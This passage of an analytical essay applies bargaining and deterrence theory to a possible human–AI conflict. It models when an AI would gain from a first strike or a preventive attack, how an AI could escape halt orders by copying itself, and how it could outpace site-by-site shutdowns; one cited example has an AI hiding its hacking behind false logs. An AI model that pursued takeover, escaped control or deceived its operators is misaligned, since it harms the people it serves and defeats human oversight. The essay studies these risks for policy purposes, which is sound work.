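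Human enemies have often settled on limits without negotiating, such as stopping at a coastline or not using gas. Goldstein, following Schelling, argues that such limits work best when both sides have something similar to lose. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory of their own, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. A human strike on a single data centre, meant as a limited measure, could therefore look to the AI like the start of a campaign to destroy it.

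### When no peaceful split can last

The games above fix the value of peace in advance, but in the bargaining model either side can offer the other a better deal. In his article, Fearon asks why such offers ever fail. He illustrates one answer with two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff to enforce a promise of peace, neither can trust the other to keep it. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim of a broken promise is dead and can't punish it.

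Fearon's condition for a lasting peace can be derived from a model in which the AI (side A) and humans (side B) are fighting over something worth 1 in total. A peaceful split gives the AI *x* and humans 1 − *x*. The AI wins a war with probability *p*<sub>f</sub> if it strikes first and *p*<sub>s</sub> if it strikes second. War costs the AI *c*<sub>A</sub> and humans *c*<sub>B</sub>.

If the AI strikes first, it can expect *p*<sub>f</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>, so it keeps the peace only if *x* is at least that large. If humans strike first, they win with probability 1 − *p*<sub>s</sub> and can expect 1 − *p*<sub>s</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub>. They keep the peace only if 1 − *x* is at least that large, which means that *x* can be no more than *p*<sub>s</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. A split that satisfies both sides exists only if

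*p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> ≤ *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

The advantage of striking first must be no larger than the combined cost of war.

Suppose that the AI's chance of winning is 0.8 if it strikes first and 0.4 if it strikes second, and that war costs each side 0.15. The AI then needs a share of at least 0.65, but humans will not let it have more than 0.55. The first-strike advantage of 0.4 exceeds the combined costs of 0.3, so no split satisfies both sides. If the AI's chances were 0.6 and 0.45, the advantage would be 0.15, and any split that gave the AI between 0.45 and 0.60 would satisfy both.

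In the first case, both sides may prefer peace to the war they end up with. If they attacked at the same moment and the AI had a 0.6 chance of winning, the war would be worth 0.45 to the AI and 0.25 to humans. Splitting the total 60–40 in the AI's favor would be better for both. But either side could do better still by breaking that agreement with a surprise attack, which would get the AI 0.65 if it struck first, or humans 0.45 if they did.

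Protecting either side's forces would make peace possible, though on different terms. If humans hardened their denial capacity so that the AI's chance of winning after striking first fell from 0.8 to 0.6, peace would hold if the AI's share were between 0.45 and 0.55. If the AI spread itself over more sites, so that its chance of winning after a human first strike rose from 0.4 to 0.6, its share would have to be between 0.65 and 0.75 for peace to hold. An AI that is harder to destroy can therefore make a crisis more stable while leaving humans a smaller share.

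The condition applies only to an advantage in the chance of winning. Fearon found that if striking first only reduced the attacker's losses from the war, it would narrow the range of workable splits without creating this problem of trust. A military technology that made both total victory and total defeat more likely could even widen the range, because states that care most about survival would be more afraid to fight.

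Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages alone often rule out every peaceful settlement. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, yet their countries had been at peace with the same weapons until then, and the advantage became a concern only late in the crisis. First-strike advantages more plausibly reduce the number of workable agreements, which makes other obstacles more likely to prevent one. The European example may be too reassuring for the human-AI case, because a disarming strike on denial capacity would try to remove the enemy's whole ability to fight in one blow, which no army in 1914 could hope to do.

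The model also applies only if both sides can make an agreement and keep it. Commenters on Goldstein's forum introduction to his paper doubted this. One thought it unlikely that either humans or AIs would act as a unified party. Goldstein answers this objection by allowing for several AIs acting together. Another commenter compared AI doom to a hurricane or an asteroid, with which nobody can negotiate. An AI of that kind would not fear humans either, so human restraint would not make it less likely to attack, and humans could rely only on their physical ability to stop it.

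### Hidden strength

Even when a workable split exists, the two sides may miss it because they disagree about who would win a war. Goldstein uses a version of the model in which war destroys a fixed fraction of what the sides are fighting over. Suppose this fraction is 0.2 and both sides give the AI a 0.7 chance of victory. War is then worth 0.56 to the AI and 0.24 to humans, so peace leaves an extra 0.2 to share between them. But if each side believes its own chance is 0.7, each will demand at least 0.56, and no division can satisfy both.

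Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI capabilities are unusually hard to measure. Nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. Humans and AI have never fought a war, and the weapons would be unfamiliar. Researchers have relatively little insight into how an AI will pursue its goals, and its behaviour may change in a new environment.

These reasons show only that the outcome would be hard to predict. As Goldstein recognises, two sides can be equally uncertain and still agree on the odds. He argues that they could disagree because humans and AIs may analyse evidence differently, because of bluffing, or because of human overconfidence. People who regard AI systems as docile tools may think they are certain to win and see no need to bargain.

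Each side could correct the other's mistake by revealing its strength, but doing so might destroy that strength. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and an effective plan. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its forces, and explaining the plan would have helped Russia counter it.

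An AI that had found a way to disable human denial capacity would, like Japan, have difficulty revealing its advantage, because humans would try to fix the weakness as soon as they learned of it. Humans with a hidden means of retaliation would have a similar problem. They would need the AI to believe that the means exists, but the evidence that would convince the AI might also help it find and destroy the means.

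### Growing strength and the off-switch

War can also break out between two sides that agree about their relative strength, if that strength is changing. Suppose that humans are stronger than the AI now but will be weaker from the next period on. Each period is worth 1 unit, and the discount factor is 0.9, so the whole future is worth 10. If humans attack now, they win with probability 0.8 and lose 1 unit to the fighting either way, so war is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 to them.

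After the shift, humans' chance of winning is only 0.3. A war would then be worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 to them, or 1.8 in present terms, and the AI would have no reason to offer them more than that. Even if the AI conceded everything in the current period, humans would get only 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 by waiting, much less than they would get by attacking now.

In Fearon's general formula, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, and γ is the discount factor. The declining side attacks if

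γ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − γ)².

With the numbers above, humans would prefer war if the AI's chance of winning were set to rise from 0.2 to more than about 0.23. The threshold is so low because the whole shift comes at once, when the AI has only one period's worth of concessions to offer, and because in the model the rising side dictates terms afterwards.

Humans in this example could attack without believing that the AI will ever attack them. Fearon stresses that a declining state fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Even a sincere promise by the AI never to use violence would not remove the problem, since the AI could still use its stronger position to demand more. Humans would have to believe that it would keep its demands low after it no longer needed to.

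Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts in the AI's favour. Models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. AI systems may also increasingly improve their own successors, so that each advance speeds up the next. Rendall and colleagues think the use of coding agents in AI engineering may already be an early stage of this last process. Quick shifts are especially dangerous because the declining side has less time to find allies, strengthen itself or negotiate.

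Some agreements would themselves change the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands from Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, and the Winter War followed. Fearon says they refused largely because they could not trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more. Goldstein argues that an off-switch presents the same difficulty. An AI that accepted one would become weaker and would have to trust humans not to exploit its weakness. If humans instead gave an AI the right to improve itself, it would become stronger, and they would have to trust it not to exploit its strength. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited right to self-improvement grants a limited increase in power.

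Goldstein's conclusion is probably too strong when applied to self-improvement. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models states that repeatedly divide territory, with each division affecting their chances of winning a war in the next period. War never occurs in the model if three conditions hold: the states do not enjoy risk for its own sake, they can divide the territory as finely as they like, and their chances of winning change smoothly with the amount they hold. The stronger side takes a little at a time and the weaker side prefers each loss to a war, so the two sides can bargain over limited increases in power.

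An off-switch fits these conditions less well, because either it works or it doesn't. It resembles the mountain range or river in Fearon's paper, where holding land on the far side gives a state a sudden military advantage and war becomes possible again. The two sides might make the shift in power less sudden by agreeing on switches that cover only some of the AI's data centres. That would help only if losing those data centres weakened the AI gradually. If they were the only ones that mattered to a war, the shift would be just as sudden.

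Peaceful bargaining of this kind may still end badly for the weaker side. When small gains in territory bring large gains in military strength, the initially weaker state in Fearon's model gradually loses everything, or nearly everything, without a war. Humans who bargained away control in small steps could avoid war with an AI and still lose almost all their influence over the future.

### Who has reason to strike early

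Humans are the declining side in these examples, so the motive for a preventive attack is mainly theirs. An AI that expects to grow stronger gains by waiting, if it survives. Goldstein notes that a rising power may foresee a preventive attack and strike first. An AI that did this would be acting out of fear of what humans will do, not because it expected to decline.

Suppose that an AI bent on takeover would have a 0.5 chance of success today and a 0.9 chance in a year, and that a human attack in the meantime would destroy it. It does better by waiting unless the chance of a human attack exceeds 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. If its chance of success today is already 0.85, that threshold falls to about 0.06. An AI that is improving quickly may therefore do better by waiting even when a human attack is fairly likely. Once its progress slows, a modest rise in the chance of a human attack might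 be enough to make it attack first.

A particular AI may also be in decline while AI in general grows stronger. If its owner plans to replace it within months with a successor that has different goals, the AI has only that long to act, which would give it a preventive motive of its own. A human programme to protect denial capacity could create a similar motive if the AI could see that its chance of disarming humans was about to fall.

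Humans may be slow to act on their own preventive motive. Rendall and colleagues, discussing wars between states over AI, expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think this complacency lowers the risk of preventive war but may also lead governments to underestimate the danger of a rogue AI. An AI that knew of this complacency would have less reason to strike first, but could not count on it to last after a serious incident.

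In Baliga and Sjöström's model, by contrast, a rising power becomes more aggressive as it gets stronger, while the established power becomes more cautious. If the established power starts out much stronger, the risk of conflict increases at first, then falls once the rising power is strong enough that the established power gives way. But this version of the model gives the players no future to consider, so it leaves out both the humans' reason to attack early and the AI's reason to wait.

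An AI waiting to see whether humans would attack would still have to judge their intentions, often from actions with ordinary explanations. Companies routinely retrain and retire their models, and Salib and Goldstein count both as attacks because either would stop a misaligned AI from pursuing its goals. The AI might not be able to tell a planned replacement from the start of a preventive campaign. If it secretly copied itself as a precaution, humans who found the copy could easily mistake it for preparation for a takeover.

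## What humans could do to AI infrastructure

The last factor in the retaliation probability is the chance that an attack on the AI's infrastructure succeeds once ordered. This chance is easiest to judge when the AI has not yet struck, the switches and weapons work, and the people who control them are willing to use them. Humans are unlikely to do better after a first strike than before it, so this case gives an upper limit.

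Humans' options range from a command that stops a single computing job to nuclear explosions in space. *AI Kill Switches*, a short guide for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, points out that every kind of shutdown has an owner with the technical means to carry it out, who is not necessarily the company that built the AI. Whoever orders a shutdown has to know where the trouble is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and whom to call. Broad measures require less precise knowledge but harm more people unconnected to the incident.

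### Halt orders

The mildest measure is for a developer to stop its own model. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a system that tracks the company's research jobs that run a model, such as training, testing and data processing, and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the mechanism. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a problem, they either raise an alert or pause the job themselves, depending on the risk. Control Room receives the job's identifier, and when the job next requests access to the model, the servers check its permission and refuse. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay, which arises because the servers keep temporary copies of these permissions. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off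 or tampers with it, the servers refuse every request until it works again, so an AI could not free itself simply by breaking the system.

The 35 seconds start at the decision to stop, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and decide. This earlier stage has failed before. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, writes that OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures were an AI that got round its restrictions and an alert that did not lead to the expected stop.

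When the developer orders a halt, it loses little more than some computing time. Control Room already covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, and the company has separate arrangements for withdrawing a model from public use. But the method works only because every job needs authorization from OpenAI's servers, so it would not stop a copy of the model running on someone else's hardware.

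This limits how much halt orders contribute to deterrence. An AI that still runs only on its developer's servers could be halted on any day, which adds to *q*, its danger in peacetime. If it began its attack by copying itself elsewhere, the halt order would no longer reach it and would add nothing to *s*. A very good halt system could therefore, on its own, push *q* above *s* and make attacking more attractive. The system would still be worth having if it stopped the AI from escaping.

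Governments can also make a developer switch off a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone, and did so. It restored public access to Fable 5 on 30 June. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) criticises the order as a blunt tool, used because the government had no standard procedure for judging such risks. The order's legal basis is also uncertain, because it relied on export law and the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model on an American server.

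The episode shows that a single letter can cut off access to a leading model worldwide. It is weak evidence about a hostile AI, since the company obeyed and nothing suggests that the models tried to stay in use.

### Power and network links

Halt orders fail when the developer has no control over the hardware. In an example from *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a mid-sized firm licenses an advanced model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and hides this from the firm with false logs. The original developer cannot switch it off, but investigators could find the building where it is running.

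Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, from the most precise to the most disruptive.

| Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Developer or deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| Voluntary disconnection and cancelled credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that no human knows about |
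| Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies run on hardware the developer does not control |
| Shutdown of the site | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Forced disconnection from networks | Network companies and the site's operator | Many firms must act, and one missed connection is enough |
| Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

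Colgan and colleagues call cutting grid power a weak backstop at best. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. If an AI escaped its deployer's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its power quickly. If the firms involved would not act voluntarily, officials would realistically need a court order. Current policy proposals mostly concern who should decide to stop an AI rather than how to carry out that decision.

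The legal obstacles matter most in the early stages of a conflict. Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous AI for their example because officials facing a threat to civilisation might quickly disregard the law. But cutting off one site would also be least disruptive and most likely to work in the early stages. By the time the danger was obvious enough for officials to disregard the law, the AI might be running in many more places.

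Cutting a site's network links leaves the AI running but unable to act outside the building. Like a power cut, it has the advantage of being reversible. Either action mainly harms the site's other customers, who lose their services only for as long as the outage lasts.

### Strikes on data centres

Armed forces could destroy a data centre even if it had backup generators and its operator refused to cooperate. A prepared government could probably do so within hours of deciding to. The attack might kill staff, and it would destroy the property and data of every other customer. On foreign soil, it would also be an act of war. The government could not undo the damage if it turned out to be wrong about the AI. Humans would therefore be unlikely to bomb a data centre on suspicion alone, so this option adds less to *q* than a halt order does. It could add more to *s*, because after an AI attack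 the harm from bombing would seem smaller and the evidence would be clearer.

A strike on one data centre would not stop an AI that was running in several. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres, as Vox notes in an article on shutting down a rogue AI. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could train one. Destroying the largest data centres might keep an AI from training a more capable successor but leave it plenty of places to run.

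Suppose that an AI runs at ten sites and that humans have a 0.9 chance of knocking out each one, independently of the others. If the AI can carry on from any single site, humans have to destroy all ten, which has a probability of 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35. Even if human forces were certain to survive and to receive an order, this would not deter the greedy AI, whose threshold was about 0.47, though it would deter the contented one, whose threshold was about 0.09. To deter the greedy AI, humans would need a success rate of about 0.93 at each site. If there were fifty sites and the success rate at each were still 0.9, the chance of destroying them all would be about 0.005.

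The result is very different if the AI needs at least five of its ten sites to keep functioning. Humans then have to knock out only six, and they succeed more than 99% of the time. The AI's survival therefore depends mostly on how little hardware it can run on. An AI that can run on a few rented servers is hard to destroy, while one that needs a lot of hardware is vulnerable even if that hardware is spread over several continents.

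These figures assume that the AI stays where it is. Colgan and colleagues warn that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an AI can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. If humans needed a day to find and shut down each site and the AI could open a new one every twelve hours, it would have a net gain of one site a day. The spread of chips and model copies makes it easier for the AI to re-establish itself and limits every measure that works site by site.

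### RAND's study of global measures

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three ways humans might try to stop an AI that had already spread around the world: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, an internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools. Vermeer chose these because they might have global reach and because the United States might be able to use them alone and at short notice.

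The paper assumes that the rogue AI has spread across the globe or soon will, and that it can survive without human maintainers. It also assumes that the authorities have already concluded that the AI poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and to the continuity of the US government. Vermeer set aside local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, as well as attempts to deter or persuade the AI. The paper also leaves out strikes on power stations and computing sites, because a first look suggested that they would be hard to carry out on a global scale.

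A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can send damaging voltages through electronics on the ground. The attack would help humans only if it harmed the AI's hardware more than their own ability to keep fighting, and Vermeer doubts that it would. Building materials weaken the pulse considerably. A windowless, metal-clad building reduces the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and the ordinary construction of large computing facilities may shield them well. Power lines are probably more vulnerable than the computers, but people also depend on electricity, and an AI with shielded robots or good backups might recover faster than they would.

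The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion is strong only over an area on the order of 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. At the same rate, covering all of the world's land would take some 1,500. The explosions would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond with their own weapons. The effect on electronics is also impossible to know without trying it. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold, and that where the targets are known, cutting the power to a group of data centres would probably be a better choice.

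Humans could shut down the internet to try to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. This would not remove existing copies, which humans would have to hunt for without the internet. They would also lose much of what now runs over it, including parts of the financial system, public safety, industry and the armed forces.

Vermeer considers attacks on three parts of the internet:

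- Routing, the system by which networks find paths for traffic. The United States would need simultaneous control of nearly all the largest network providers, and most of them are probably outside the country.
- The domain name system, which translates the names of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. This makes it the easier target politically. But stored copies would keep many lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
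- Physical connections. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disconnecting them all would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

Physical connections are more concentrated than these totals suggest. Undersea cables carry over 99 per cent of traffic between continents, and in 2016 an estimated 50 to 70 per cent of all internet traffic passed through data centres in one American county. Vermeer thinks disabling 10 to 20 of the largest exchange points and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Private links, satellites and connections within countries would remain, however. A shutdown might slow an AI that needed to move large amounts of data, but it would have much less effect on copies that could work alone or exchange short messages.

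The third option is to use AI against AI. One version, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. Another, hunter/killer AI, would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Neither tool existed when Vermeer wrote. Both would have to break into computers about as well as their opponent. A hunter independent enough to win might not stay under human control, and restrictions meant to prevent that might make it lose. If humans still held the data centres, however, the hunter could have whole data centres to itself while the rogue AI had to use whatever computing power it could find, and that advantage might be enough.

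Vermeer rates the AI tools as more likely to work than the other two options but still highly speculative, and concludes that existing technology may offer no effective way to stop a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. Combining the options might help, for example by sending in the hunters and then shutting down the internet to keep surviving copies from spreading, but even this could fail. Vermeer argues above all for preventing such a situation, and also recommends planning with other countries in advance, because a government that starts from nothing in a crisis is limited to what it can do alone. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises that put participants in roughly that position during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

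The conclusion is convincing for the case that Vermeer chose, but that case is close to the worst one for humans. We can infer little from it about an AI that still depends on a limited number of known sites. Vermeer also asked whether humans could defeat the AI, which is harder than deterring it. A threat to destroy most of an AI's hardware might deter it even if a few copies would survive, provided that it valued the hardware enough. But the global options would hurt humans so badly that an AI might doubt humans would ever use them.

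### Sabotage between states

Governments may also attack data centres to stop a rival government's AI project. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argued that a state seeking dominance over the others through superintelligent AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or if necessary by bombing its data centres. If every major power expects this, none has much to gain from trying. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked.

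The resemblance to nuclear deterrence is looser than the name suggests, because nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas this sabotage would come before the rival's project succeeded. The threatened attack is preventive, so it does not depend on forces that can survive a first strike by a superintelligent AI. A state that carried out the sabotage too late might not be able to try again.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were describing deterrence between governments. A government that gives in to the threat loses a project but survives, and it can show its rivals that it has stopped. The threat is more severe for an AI in one of the targeted data centres, because an attack could end its existence, and the AI may have no way to prevent one. Rivals would attack because of what its government was trying to build, even if the AI itself had behaved peacefully. The threat therefore raises *q*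 for the AI.

The same weapons could also raise *s*, since an AI that had disabled one country's forces might still face another's. But sabotage designed to delay a training project might not be enough to raise *s*, because it only needs to hit the few sites large enough for training. Retaliation against an AI that had already escaped would have to reach the many smaller sites where it could run.

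If the AI could disarm all these governments at once, their rivalry would make an attack more likely. Suppose that the contented AI's own government has a 0.1 chance of destroying it and that a foreign rival, acting independently, has the same chance. Each danger alone is below the AI's limit of about 0.17, so neither would make it attack. Together they give a *q* of 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, which is above the limit, so it attacks.

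## What would survive a disarming attack

After a first strike, humans could retaliate only with what the AI had failed to destroy or disable. The chance that enough of it survives is one of the three factors in the retaliation probability, and the previous section assumed it without examining it. Nuclear planners protect their forces in several ways, and an attacker would have to defeat each in a different way.

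### How nuclear forces survive

Hardening means putting weapons in reinforced silos or bunkers. An attacker usually knows where a silo is, but needs almost a direct hit to destroy it. In a 2025 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said that some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive even a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

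Dispersal spreads weapons over many sites so that one explosion cannot destroy several of them. The attacker has to hit every site at almost the same moment, or the defender may launch from the ones that remain.

Moving a missile launcher makes the attacker's information about its location go out of date. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large lorries that drive between hiding places. These launchers are easy to destroy once found, but a photograph shows only where a launcher was. Horowitz points out that the launcher may have left by the time the attacker has passed its location to a weapon and the weapon has arrived.

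Submarines are both mobile and hidden. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who joined Lalwani in the 80,000 Hours interview, said that finding them means searching tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar is little use because seawater blocks it. Low-frequency sound travels far enough, but the sea is noisy and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other.

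An attacker has to succeed many times against a large arsenal, and it needs several methods at once if the weapons are of different kinds. The United States has nuclear missiles in silos and on submarines, as well as bombers. A method that finds every American submarine still leaves the silos, whereas Britain relies on submarines alone.

The protection these methods give a force depends on its state of alert. In peacetime, as Pimpale explains in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, bombers stand at known airfields, and most navies have only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. An attacker that struck without warning would therefore have to find only a few submarines, though it would also have to hit everything else before the defender could launch. Human denial capacity may have the same weakness if it is ready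 only after somebody has raised the alarm.

### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose that a force has *N* units and that each survives the attack with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 units, and each outcome is independent, there is about an 88 per cent chance that at least one unit survives. Even if the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each unit, there would be about an 18 per cent chance that at least one survived.

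These results depend heavily on the word "independently". A common-mode failure is a single cause that disables many supposedly independent units at once, such as a faulty part that they all contain or a software update that they all install. If the chance of such a failure is *f*, the chance that at least one unit survives falls to

(1 − *f*)(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>).

With *f* at 0.3, the chance that at least one of the 20 units survives falls from 0.88 to 0.61. Doubling the force to 40 units raises that chance to 0.69, and no number of extra units can raise it above 0.7. Halving *f* to 0.15 helps more than doubling the force, since it raises the chance for the original 20 units to about 0.75.

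Using different kinds of units raises the maximum chance that something survives. If the 20 units are split evenly between two kinds that share no weakness, and each kind has its own 0.3 chance of a common-mode failure, the chance that something survives is about 0.70, compared with 0.61 for 20 units of one kind. With many units of both kinds, it approaches 0.91.

The ceiling can determine whether deterrence is possible. Suppose that survivors have a 0.8 chance of receiving an order and that an ordered attack works with probability 0.8. Deterring the greedy AI, whose threshold is about 0.47, then requires a survival chance of at least 0.73. A force with a 0.3 chance of common-mode failure cannot reach that figure at any size. The 20-unit force reaches it if humans reduce *f* to about 0.17.

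One surviving unit may also be too few. A single missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, enough to devastate a country, but humans trying to disable an AI at several sites might need three of the 20 units. The chance that at least three survive is only 0.32, or 0.23 after allowing for common-mode failure.

### Better aim and better sensors

Both hardening and concealment have become less reliable since the Cold War. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued this in a 2017 policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. At those rates, one warhead aimed at each of 200 silos would have left about 182 intact in 1985, but only about 20 in 2017.

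Accuracy also makes it easier to send several warheads at each silo. Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88*, a review of the longer article behind the brief, that a warhead that exploded slightly off target could destroy or deflect the next one. An accurate warhead either destroys the silo or fails in flight, and if it fails, it does not interfere with the next one. If failures are independent, two warheads per silo would leave about two of 200 silos intact, and three per silo would have about an 82 per cent chance of destroying them all.

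The evidence on concealment is less direct. Lieber and Press cite better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and note that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Ludvik accepts the trend but points out that secrecy forced Lieber and Press to rely on old submarine data, which do not show how vulnerable submarines are now. Lieber and Press also studied how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads, but acknowledge in a footnote that the results do not apply directly to countries as large as Russia or China.

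In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) goes further, writing that AI, combined with space sensors, drones and hacked phones, can now track moving targets that until recently nobody could follow reliably, including submarines and many missiles. An example from business is car insurers, which follow their customers' driving through a phone app. But customers install the app in return for a discount, while a submarine crew does everything it can to avoid detection. The example shows what AI can do with plentiful data, which anyone searching for a submarine lacks.

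### Could AI make a disarming strike possible?

Researchers disagree about whether a country with a large lead in AI could disarm a nuclear rival. Pimpale thinks it could, possibly by the mid-2030s, arguing that the cost of an attack has protected nuclear forces more than physical limits have, and that AI could make weapons and satellites much cheaper by automating most of the engineering and paperwork. Fearon disagrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and Perry World House. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are also sceptical.

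Pimpale proposes finding submarines from space. A moving submarine sometimes leaves a wake that radar satellites can detect, and certain lasers can detect even a stationary one down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Satellites would detect each submarine only briefly, so underwater drones would then have to follow it.

Winter-Levy doubts that drones could track missile submarines, because most have little endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing their position. Horowitz adds that tracking would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI. The defender could also jam the sensors, sabotage those near its own coast, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon mentions a suggestion that worried governments could move their missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where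 hostile navies cannot follow.

From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. So concealment at sea can fail for years at a time. But Winter-Levy thinks even the Navy's advantage never came close to making a disarming strike possible.

**Mobile launchers.** The sceptics concede more here. Winter-Levy calls finding launchers a proven use of AI, since the United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search and bomb. Yet defenders have cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads, dummy launchers and faster driving. Pimpale agrees that defenders could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but expects an attacker with better AI to overcome them even faster.

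Pimpale regards missile defence as what makes a disarming attack workable, because some weapons would survive even a very good first strike. Present defences are far too small. The United States has 44 long-range interceptors, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each incoming missile, it could engage eleven missiles and would have about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all, assuming each interceptor's chance of hitting is independent.

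Pimpale imagines a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors in space. To show how AI could make this affordable, Pimpale supposes that a missile costs $1 million and that the cost of the interceptor needed to stop it falls from $10 million to $100,000. That is a hundredfold reduction, but the same article forecasts that AI could cut military costs tenfold. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, which is the same as the missile and probably still more expensive than a decoy. The longer version of the argument mentions "orders of magnitude", but the conclusion depends on which forecast is right.

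The sceptics add that even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, partly out of concern about American missile defences, and Fearon thinks other states would also find ways round a shield.

The sceptics' best argument, which applies to every part of the plan, is that nobody can practise a disarming strike on the real target. Fearon describes a sequence of thousands of uncertain steps, many of which depend on hardware that has never worked together in a war, and doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. If a strike needed a thousand independent steps and each worked 999 times in 1,000, the strike would succeed about 37 per cent of the time. Spare weapons and backup plans would improve the odds, but the attacker could not test those together either.

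Malicious software would also be hard to test. An attacker that tried it on a rival's nuclear network might appear to be starting a war, so it would have to practise on a model of the network. The model could be no more accurate than the attacker's knowledge of the network, which is a closely guarded secret. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report of where every Chinese nuclear weapon was, and then act on it.

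### Who adapts faster

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Lieber and Press expect the most powerful countries to keep survivable forces and weaker ones to struggle to do so. Fearon allows that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against unchanged forces, and expects more danger from mutual fear in a crisis than from a planned attack. Their remaining disagreement is about whether the defender would respond in time.

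Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI could be ready in two to five years. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Rodriguez, Winter-Levy accepts that there could be dangerous periods if AI progressed faster than other states could adapt. Rivals might not notice that an adversary had become much better at analysing data it already had, though they would notice thousands of new satellites and interceptors. Winter-Levy still expects armed forces to need time to test the technology and change their doctrine, even if it appeared overnight.

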